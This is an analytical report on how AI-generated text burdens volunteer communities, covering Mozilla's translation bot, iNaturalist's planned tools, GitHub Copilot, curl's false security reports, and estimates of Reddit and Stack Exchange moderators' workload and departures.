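Mozilla now says the bot is meant to "support, not replace" volunteers. The Japanese version of its help page, *SUMO では機械翻訳はどのように機能しますか?*, tells translators that the community remains in control. A notice at the top says the page is a machine translation that no human has reviewed.

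### iNaturalist's grant from Google

On iNaturalist, which had more than 3.7 million users in June 2025, people post photographs of plants, animals and fungi, and other users identify the species. On 10 June 2025 the non-profit that runs the site announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's philanthropic arm to build generative AI tools that would "improve the identification experience", as Scientific American reported. Google had announced the grant a day earlier, when iNaturalist's site had little information about it, and many users assumed the worst.

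iNaturalist already used AI. Its software suggests a species from a photograph, but doesn't explain the suggestion. The new tools were to help people learn how to tell similar species apart, a skill that experienced identifiers often pass on in comments.

Some critics objected to the environmental cost of generative AI. Another wrote in the forum discussion *What is this* that iNaturalist was "a source of truth" and that generative models have an incurable habit of producing plausible but baseless information. Calling the habit incurable was too strong, since newer models invent less. But the fear of plausible errors made particular sense on iNaturalist, which treats an identification as reliable once at least two people, and more than two-thirds of those who have weighed in, agree on it. That works if they judge independently, but if two beginners follow the same mistaken tip, their mistake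 can become a record that researchers use.

Experts would then have to find and overrule these records. They couldn't simply search for AI text, because a beginner's confident but wrong identification looks much like a chatbot's.

Some iNaturalist users said they were deleting their accounts, but there seems to be no reliable count of how many did. The staff responded largely by explaining their plans. Two users talked in person for three hours with Scott Loarie, the executive director. One, who had seriously considered deleting their account, wrote afterwards that the conversation had "completely alleviated" their concern. That message was reposted under the title *Google bribes iNaturalist to use generative AI*.

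That suggests some of the anger came from a lack of information, as the Wikimedia Foundation also concluded about the reaction to its summaries. But it is only one person's reaction, and a director can't spend three hours with every worried user. The conversation also gave identifiers no vote on the project. Their main advantage was that they objected while iNaturalist still had to design its tool, whereas Mozilla's translators objected to one that was already replacing their work.

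### GitHub's assistant and the right to refuse it

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stores the code of millions of software projects. Anyone can usually report a problem in a public project by opening an issue, or propose a change to its code by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers, many of them unpaid, read these and decide how to respond.

On 19 May 2025 GitHub announced that its AI assistant, Copilot, could write issues. A user could upload a picture with a few words of context, and Copilot would fill in the form. The company promised that this would be faster "without sacrificing quality", according to Slashdot's *GitHub Users Angry at the Prospect of AI-Written Issues From Copilot*. It saved time for the person reporting the problem, but the maintainer would get a longer text that might contain no more information than the picture and the few words.

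Andi McClure, a software developer, asked GitHub to let maintainers block issues and pull requests written by Copilot. Gooding (2025) reported in *Open Source Maintainers Demand Ability to Block Copilot-Generated Issues and PRs* that the request had more than 500 upvotes by the next day. According to FeedBagel's *GitHub Developers Protest Forced Copilot AI Integration, Seek Alternatives*, the request became the most popular discussion on GitHub's community forum in 12 months, but the company still had not answered it. The second most popular was a complaint that users could not turn off Copilot's code reviews. However, the button for creating issues with Copilot disappeared from GitHub's page for new issues.

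In June 2025, people with personal repositories had to switch on Copilot's coding agent, which writes pull requests, before anyone could use it there, according to GitHub's instructions at the time. By 2026 the agent was on by default in all repositories. Owners can now refuse the agent, as McClure asked, in repositories that belong to their personal account, but they have to know about the setting.

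Blocking Copilot's agent doesn't keep out AI-written code, because a contributor can generate a change with another company's model and submit it under their own name. GitHub has no reliable way to detect this. In February 2026 it added broader settings that let a project limit pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off. These settings keep out AI-written code from outsiders by blocking all code from outsiders, which is a serious drawback for a project that finds its future maintainers among strangers who submit useful fixes.

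GitHub acted faster on a smaller matter. On 20 July 2026 it released Code Quality, a tool that automatically added Copilot as a reviewer to every pull request in repositories that enabled the tool. By 7 August it had turned off the automatic assignment. GitHub (2026) wrote, "You told us that adding a reviewer should be your choice." GitHub gave up little, because projects that want Copilot's reviews can still ask for them.

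### What false reports cost curl

The maintainers of curl, a program that many devices and applications use to transfer data, had a harder problem than unwanted pull requests. They offered money to anyone who found a security flaw, and a chatbot can write a convincing, technically detailed report of a flaw that doesn't exist. A security team can't safely ignore such a report without checking it.

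Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote in a July 2025 blog post that the project was receiving about two security reports a week. Each took up half an hour to three hours for three or four members of a seven-person team. About 5 percent of that year's reports had described real vulnerabilities, down from more than 15 percent in earlier years.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of what it cost to find one real flaw:

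| Share of reports that are valid | Reports read per real flaw | Hours if checks are quick (3 people, 30 minutes) | Hours if checks are slow (4 people, 3 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 7 | 10 | 80 |
| 5% | 20 | 30 | 240 |

The fall in report quality tripled the work needed to find each real flaw. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues have only about three hours a week for it, so one elaborate false report could use up all the time a colleague had that week.

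AI was only partly responsible for this. Stenberg classed about 20 percent of the 2025 reports as AI slop, meaning worthless AI-generated text, and 5 percent were valid. The remaining three-quarters were neither. Some of those may have been written by AI without looking it, but people had been sending curl mistaken reports long before ChatGPT. In January 2026, in etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, Stenberg blamed "AI slop and bad reports in general" and said the team had to slow the flow of reports "in order not to drown".

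The project stopped paying rewards at the end of that month. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the maintainers said the payments had encouraged people to hunt for flaws in bad faith, or invent them, and that this had overloaded the team. They also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who wasted their time. Joshua Rogers, who is known for finding bugs with AI, supported ending the payments. Honest researchers also lost their rewards, but the project could not tell their reports from the others until it had checked them.

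At the same time, curl moved its security reports from HackerOne, a platform for such reports, to GitHub. It soon called the move a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without offering rewards (curl, 2026).

AI also helped find real flaws. By January, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. In April 2026, Stenberg said that the slop had been replaced by a large volume of reports, many of them really good, which took hours of work every day. Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who were only after money, but models had also improved quickly that winter, and the two effects are hard to separate.

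In May Stenberg described the results of a scan of curl's code by Anthropic's Mythos model, which was available to open-source projects through a special scheme. The scan produced five vulnerability reports. The curl team confirmed one, judged three to be false alarms about behaviour already documented, and classed the last as an ordinary bug. One in five is much better than one in twenty, but five reports are too few to establish a rate, and experts had to examine all of them.

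Better reports also create more work, because a real flaw needs a fix, a test and a public warning, while the team can close a false report once it has disproved it. curl's users are safer as a result, but its maintainers may be no less busy, even though most of the reports they receive are no longer bad.

### Who could say no

| Case | Where the AI text came from | What volunteers could refuse |
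|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's support articles | The host | Individual translations, within seven days; not the bot |
| iNaturalist's planned tools | The host | Nothing formally; they could protest or leave |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Outsiders using the host's tool | The agent, in repositories they own |
| Pull requests written with other AI tools | Outsiders | All outside pull requests, including human ones |
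| Security reports to curl | Outsiders | The payment, but not the reading |

When a platform generates the text itself, it can stop with a single decision, as GitHub did with Copilot's automatic reviews, so volunteers mainly need a way to make the platform listen. Mozilla's translators had the weakest position because Mozilla's bot could publish without them and the company was willing to lose some of them to keep articles up to date.

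curl's maintainers had far more formal power than the translators. They owned their rules, ended the bounty without asking anyone and could ban whomever they liked. They still had to read the reports, because a single real flaw among twenty could expose everyone who uses curl. A Stack Overflow moderator can delete a suspected AI answer and lose at most one answer, so a ban works there. It would not work for curl, where a report written entirely by a machine may be the one that matters.

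## What studies measure about volunteers' workload and departure

curl's maintainers can say how long a false report takes them, because a small team reads every one. Nobody keeps such records for the more than 20,000 people who actively moderate Reddit, so researchers have had to estimate their hours from the traces they leave.

### What Reddit moderators' time would cost

The often-repeated figure of $3.4 million a year comes from Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*. They worked it out in four steps:

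1. They collected the private moderation logs of 126 subreddits. These list actions such as removals, approvals and bans, with the time of each. Without the bots, the logs held over 800,000 actions by more than 900 people.
2. A log shows when an action ended but not when it began. If a moderator's previous action was no more than 60 seconds earlier, the researchers took the gap as the time the new action had needed. Otherwise they used that moderator's median time for the same kind of action.
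3. They modelled how a moderator's daily working time relates to public activity, such as comments posted with an official moderator's badge. Applying the model to all 21,522 active moderators gave 466 hours of work a day in 2020.
4. They priced those hours at $20, the median rate of 31 American content moderators who advertised on the freelance marketplace Upwork. 466 hours × 365 days × $20 is $3.4 million.

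The result depends heavily on the wage used. At the median wage for moderators in the Philippines, where many social media companies hire, the same hours would cost $1.0 million, and at the American average they would cost $4.4 million. The number of hours is also uncertain, as a check by a different method gave a range of 359 to 611 hours a day.

Li and colleagues call their estimate a minimum because the study did not cover private subreddits and the logs leave out much of the work, including answering users' messages, discussing hard cases with other moderators and programming bots. Under the 60-second rule, a moderator who spends 20 minutes checking the sources of a suspicious answer before removing it is credited only with the time for a typical removal, which may be a few seconds. The data predate ChatGPT, and the method would miss most of the checking that moderators say AI text has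 added.

The 466 hours average out to about 78 seconds per active moderator per day, but the work is unevenly divided. In the logs, the median moderator worked 10 seconds a day, while the busiest tenth did 68 percent of the work. A subreddit with twenty moderators may depend on two of them, as Mozilla's Italian translations depended on one person.

Reddit would need about 59 full-time workers, each working eight hours a day, to replace the logged hours, at a cost of 2.8 percent of its 2019 revenue. This estimate values volunteers as general content moderators and leaves out their knowledge of their subjects, so it does not capture their full worth. Although a company could afford that cost, Li and colleagues think Reddit is unlikely to replace its volunteers altogether, because the volunteers know their communities. They suggest that moderators use the figure in bargaining, for example by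 asking Reddit to spend an equal amount of engineers' time on moderation tools.

Researchers still rely on the estimate. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, repeats it and notes that many moderators burn out or quit. A new estimate would need recent logs and a way to time long checks, perhaps by having some moderators keep a diary.

### How much new text is AI-generated

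In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) made an early estimate of how many new Wikipedia articles contained AI writing. They ran two detectors, the commercial GPTZero and the open-source Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set both to flag about 1 percent of articles from before March 2022, when AI writing was rare. GPTZero flagged 5.36 percent of the new articles, which left 4.36 percent after subtracting the 1 percent of expected mistakes.

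That estimate is a lower bound on AI use, since the detectors must have missed some AI text. The calculation itself may still be slightly too high, because the two detectors also flagged 39 and 31 of the 2,965 older articles, a little over 1 percent each. Correcting for those errors would bring the estimate nearer to 4 percent. Both detectors flagged 45 of the new articles, or 1.5 percent, which gives a more cautious estimate. These 45 are unlikely to be chance errors, because the detectors never flagged the same older article.

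Brooks and colleagues read the edit histories of the 45 articles. Eight advertised a business or something similar, and another eight promoted a view on a divisive political subject. One person had written several on Albanian history after changing the recorded outcome of a conflict to "Victory" in an existing article. Most of the 45 already carried a warning from an editor or a bot, so Wikipedia's reviewers had noticed problems with them, though not always that a model had written them.

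*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and estimated that 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. The study combined Binoculars with an open version of Pangram's detector and corrected for the errors of both. University researchers made this estimate and the 2024 one, but both depend partly on detectors that vendors developed.

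Among the few hundred websites with the most important links, the share was 11.6 percent. This group includes Wikimedia's sites, but also WordPress.org, Wix and Yahoo, so the figure is weak evidence about Wikipedia. It also covers all existing pages, whereas the 2024 study covered only new articles. Most of English Wikipedia's seven million articles are older than ChatGPT, so a small share of AI text across the encyclopedia could still mean a heavy load for the people who review new pages.

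Figures for Reddit are weaker. Brooks and colleagues also tested 3,000 long comments from political subreddits in 2024, and GPTZero rated fewer than 1 percent as probably AI-generated. They could not tell whether AI comments were rare, moderators had removed them, or the detector had missed them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found a sharp rise in AI posts on Reddit, Quora and Medium after ChatGPT's release. In September 2026, Gilbert gave an estimate of about 5 percent, but it can't be compared with the 2024 figure to calculate growth because the earlier sample covered only political subreddits.

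Averages can also hide large differences between communities on the same platform. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) counted uses of 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore", rather than relying on detectors. The sample was 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites, excluding Stack Overflow. From spring 2023 these words were about 14 percent more common than their earlier trend predicted. To test whether ordinary drift could explain the rise, Liu made 1,000 lists of other words with similar frequencies, and none rose more than about 7 percent.

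The rise was concentrated on sites where people seldom edit answers. On the least edited third of sites, the words became about 29 percent more common relative to the control lists, while on the most edited third they did not change. The same pattern appeared in answers that nobody had edited, so editors removing AI phrases cannot explain it. The best predictor of the rise was how often people revised their own answers. Perhaps people who care enough to return to an answer are less likely to paste in AI text, but Liu could not observe who used AI. The archive also contains only answers that survived, so a site whose moderators deleted AI text quickly would appear to have received less of it than it did.

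### Who left after ChatGPT

Early studies found that ChatGPT had drawn activity away from Stack Overflow. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* describes work by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that activity on the site fell by 25 percent within six months relative to similar sites whose users had restricted access to ChatGPT. The fall was larger for Python and JavaScript, two widely used programming languages. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), whom Liu cites, also found the largest drop on subjects that ChatGPT could handle. Reddit communities on the same subjects lost almost no activity in those months, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers.

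Findings differ on which users left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among novices and experts. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* found stronger effects on inexperienced users, and declines in both new arrivals and the share of users who stayed. It also found that the remaining questions were better on average, because simple ones were the most likely to disappear. People who answer questions therefore get fewer tedious ones, but beginners also have fewer to practise on.

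Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University followed newcomers on seven Stack Exchange sites from 2016 to 2025. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) gives the share who were still active a year after arriving.

| Sites | Before generative AI | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | 48% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 24% |
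| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | 26% |

Du and colleagues conclude that sites lost more newcomers the more easily their knowledge could be written as code or formulas. The losses follow that order across the three groups when measured in percentage points, but in relative terms Cooking and Travel did no better than the science sites. The clear difference is therefore between the two code-heavy sites and the other sites.

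The share of people with ten or more contributions who stayed did not change significantly in any group. On the code-heavy sites, it went from 57.7 to 54.1 percent. The core of regular users still shrank, because too few newcomers joined it to offset normal departures. On the Data Science site, the connected core fell from 70 people in 2019 to four in 2024. Experienced moderators usually start as newcomers, so a site can run short of them years after beginners stop returning, even if no moderator resigns in protest.

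Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland analysed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputation scores left at an accelerating rate once generative AI became widely available. InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) reports that less established users tended to leave earlier, but that their departures did not speed up in the same way. The gap between the two groups' departure rates therefore narrowed.

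Ching's result does not necessarily contradict Du's. A high reputation score takes years of approved answers, while ten contributions may take a week. The number of questions also fell by a far larger share on Stack Overflow than on Cooking or Physics. The rate at which people leave can rise over several months without a significant change in the share who remain after a year.

People can also stay but contribute less. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared Stack Overflow users in the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. Users who had mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers immediately after the release, and the decline continued. Users who had mainly asked questions appeared to write more answers on average. These users' answers also became more similar to ones that GPT-3.5 wrote for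 the same questions, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

The rising average is misleading because it came largely from occasional answerers dropping out. Before ChatGPT, 7,308 of these habitual askers had posted at least one answer. Afterwards, 3,413 did, including 611 who had not answered before. A few may have used ChatGPT to write answers they could not have written alone, but askers did not generally start answering.

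### Whether AI or the company drove them away

People may have left because an AI assistant could answer their questions, because AI-generated posts made the site less rewarding, or because of how the company behaved. The first explanation has the best evidence, at least for people who ask questions. Activity had fallen by a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, before the strike and before most contributors knew about the missing data dump. Moderators had begun suspending users by then, but the ban on AI-generated posts covered every programming language, so it cannot easily explain why activity fell furthest in Python and JavaScript.

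Comparing Stack Exchange sites supports the same explanation. Stack Exchange, Inc. hosts all seven sites in Du's study, so dislike of the company would not by itself make newcomers abandon Data Science faster than Cooking. Programmers may have followed the company's disputes more closely than cooks did, but few people in their first year on a site would have heard of them.

Ching favours the second explanation for experts and calls the process "signal compression". A good answer used to show that its author had spent years learning a subject. Ching argues that once anyone could produce a similar-looking answer, experts got less recognition for the effort and stopped making it. This fits what contributors told Wu and colleagues about wanting credit for their work.

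One of Kim and colleagues' findings counts against the idea that experts left because they felt undervalued. After ChatGPT's release, the share of established answerers' posts that askers accepted rose by about two percentage points, while the share for habitual askers fell by two. At least in the first year, askers could still recognize experts' answers or trusted the names they knew. Experts might have felt undervalued anyway, but they also had fewer questions to answer each month, and the data don't show whether someone left because they were discouraged or because they had nothing to do.

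Liu's data hint at a link between AI text and departure. The sites where AI vocabulary rose most also lost the most activity, with monthly answers roughly halving on the typical site in the least edited third. AI text may have put contributors off, but it is just as possible that these communities were weakly established and their members were quicker both to paste in AI answers and to leave.

Evidence about the company's conduct comes mostly from interviews and from contributors who announced they were leaving. Wu and colleagues show that it mattered a great deal to committed volunteers, including some who moved to Codidact and TopAnswers. Its effect is much harder to see in the totals, because a few hundred angry experts are a tiny part of a site with millions of accounts. Those experts may still do a large share of the site's reviewing, if work on Stack Exchange is as concentrated as it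 is on Reddit. The studies of departure count questions and answers, so they can miss a moderator who stops reading flags but keeps posting answers for years. To separate the three causes for moderators, researchers would need the private records of who handled flags and when, along with the reasons people gave for leaving.

### When a review queue stops clearing

Volunteers can keep up only if they have enough hours for the checks that arrive. The daily workload is:

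hours of checking = posts per day × share needing a check × minutes per check ÷ 60

A hypothetical community receives 1,000 posts a day, and 10 percent of them need a 6-minute check, which adds up to 10 hours of work. Its 24 volunteers each give half an hour a day, or 12 hours in total, so they keep up with two hours to spare.

AI text then raises the number of posts by a fifth, to 1,200. It also raises the share that need checking to 15 percent, and the average check to 8 minutes because fluent errors take longer to find. These increases multiply, so the daily workload rises from 10 hours to 24. The volunteers still have only 12 hours, so the backlog grows by 90 posts a day and reaches 2,700 after a month.

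| Illustrative case | Posts a day | Checks needed | Hours of work | Volunteer hours | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI text | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 12 | Stable |
| After AI text | 1,200 | 180 | 24 | 12 | Grows by 90 a day |
| With a fast deletion rule | 1,200 | 180 | 13.5 | 12 | Grows by 20 a day |
| With a posting limit | 1,140 | 120 | 16 | 12 | Grows by 30 a day |
| With both | 1,140 | 120 | 9 | 12 | Stable |
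| With both, after 6 volunteers leave | 1,140 | 120 | 9 | 9 | No spare time, so it grows |

With a fast deletion rule such as Wikipedia's G15, volunteers settle half the 180 cases in one minute each. The rule alone would stop the backlog from growing only if it covered at least 103 cases. A posting limit, like Stack Overflow's 30-minute wait for new users, prevents 60 posts a day that would have needed checking. Volunteers are still short of time with either measure alone, but have enough with both.

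In the last case the work exactly matches the hours available, which is not sustainable because the number of posts varies from day to day. Volunteers fall behind on busy days and cannot save spare time from quiet days for later. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and a single reviewer who is always available, the average number of posts in the queue is *r* ÷ (1 − *r*), where *r* is the workload divided by the capacity. The average is 5 posts at 83 percent of capacity (the first case in the table), 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent. At 100 percent it has no limit. Real volunteers are not always available, so they need more spare capacity than the reviewer in the model.

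A real backlog doesn't grow forever, because moderators skip the oldest reports and users stop filing new ones. Readers then find posts that nobody has checked. A short queue can therefore mean either that a community is keeping up with its workload or that people have stopped reporting posts. The number of posts can also fall faster than the number of volunteers, as has probably happened on Stack Overflow.

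### What AI can take over from reviewers

Moderators have long used software to save time, and many welcome it when they control it. Charcoal's volunteers built SmokeDetector themselves, and more than 700 subreddits tried Reddit's Rules Hub. Even before ChatGPT, some volunteer moderators were interested in having Reddit hire paid moderators to work alongside them, according to Li and colleagues.

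Like Rules Hub, OpenAI's model gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written rule to a post, and also explains its decision. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that such models could outperform human moderators and spare them time and distress. Neumann, Turk and colleagues also note biases and weaker performance in languages other than English, but expect these problems to shrink as models improve.

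Accuracy is hard to define for many of the cases that take moderators longest. The Reddit moderators in *The Gray Area* sometimes disagreed about the same community's posts. When they disagree, a model can't match all of them, and a single accuracy score doesn't show this. Spam is easier to score because nearly everyone agrees on it, but moderators need less help with it.

In the illustrative queue, volunteers with 12 hours a day can keep up after AI text arrives only if a tool cuts the average check from 8 minutes to less than 4. A tool that finds the sentence a citation is supposed to support might do that. One that only labels a post "suspicious" would save little time, because somebody still has to read the post and look up its claims.

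Letting the model remove posts without review would save moderators much more time. Suppose it screened all 1,200 posts and wrongly removed 2 percent of the 1,020 acceptable ones, or about 20 people's posts a day. If all 20 people appealed, and each appeal took 15 minutes, moderators would spend 5 hours a day on appeals instead of 24 on checks. But many would probably not appeal, and some would be newcomers who never posted again. The moderators' workload would look lighter partly because the errors harmed other people instead of adding to the moderators' work.

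In addition to objecting to errors, Neumann and colleagues argue that moderation is how a community governs itself, and that giving its written rules to a model does not reproduce this. Moderators discuss borderline cases, hear appeals and change a rule when members' views change, and the written rules contain only part of what they know. The developer's instructions to the model also take priority over the community's. Moderators might start rewriting their rules in whatever form the model applies most reliably. Some may keep the instructions secret to prevent evasion, as Stack Exchange's moderators did with their signs of AI authorship, so members would not know which rules the model was applying to them.

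Neumann and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they do not measure how often it does. Human moderation also often falls short of their description. On a busy subreddit, one tired volunteer may remove a post in seconds without discussing it with anyone, and a model that gives a reason for every decision could be an improvement. In their recommendation, Neumann and colleagues accept models that assist or supplement people, provided that members can contest the decisions and a person takes responsibility for them.

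Their most persuasive point is that people who apply a rule every day notice when it has stopped making sense or when a new kind of abuse appears. If a model handles all the routine cases, moderators see only the unusual ones and the appeals, and new volunteers have nothing easy to start on, as Michele Rodaro found when Mozilla's bot took over the simple translations. Moderators could still learn some of this by regularly reading a random sample of the model's decisions, but that would take some of the time the model was supposed to save.
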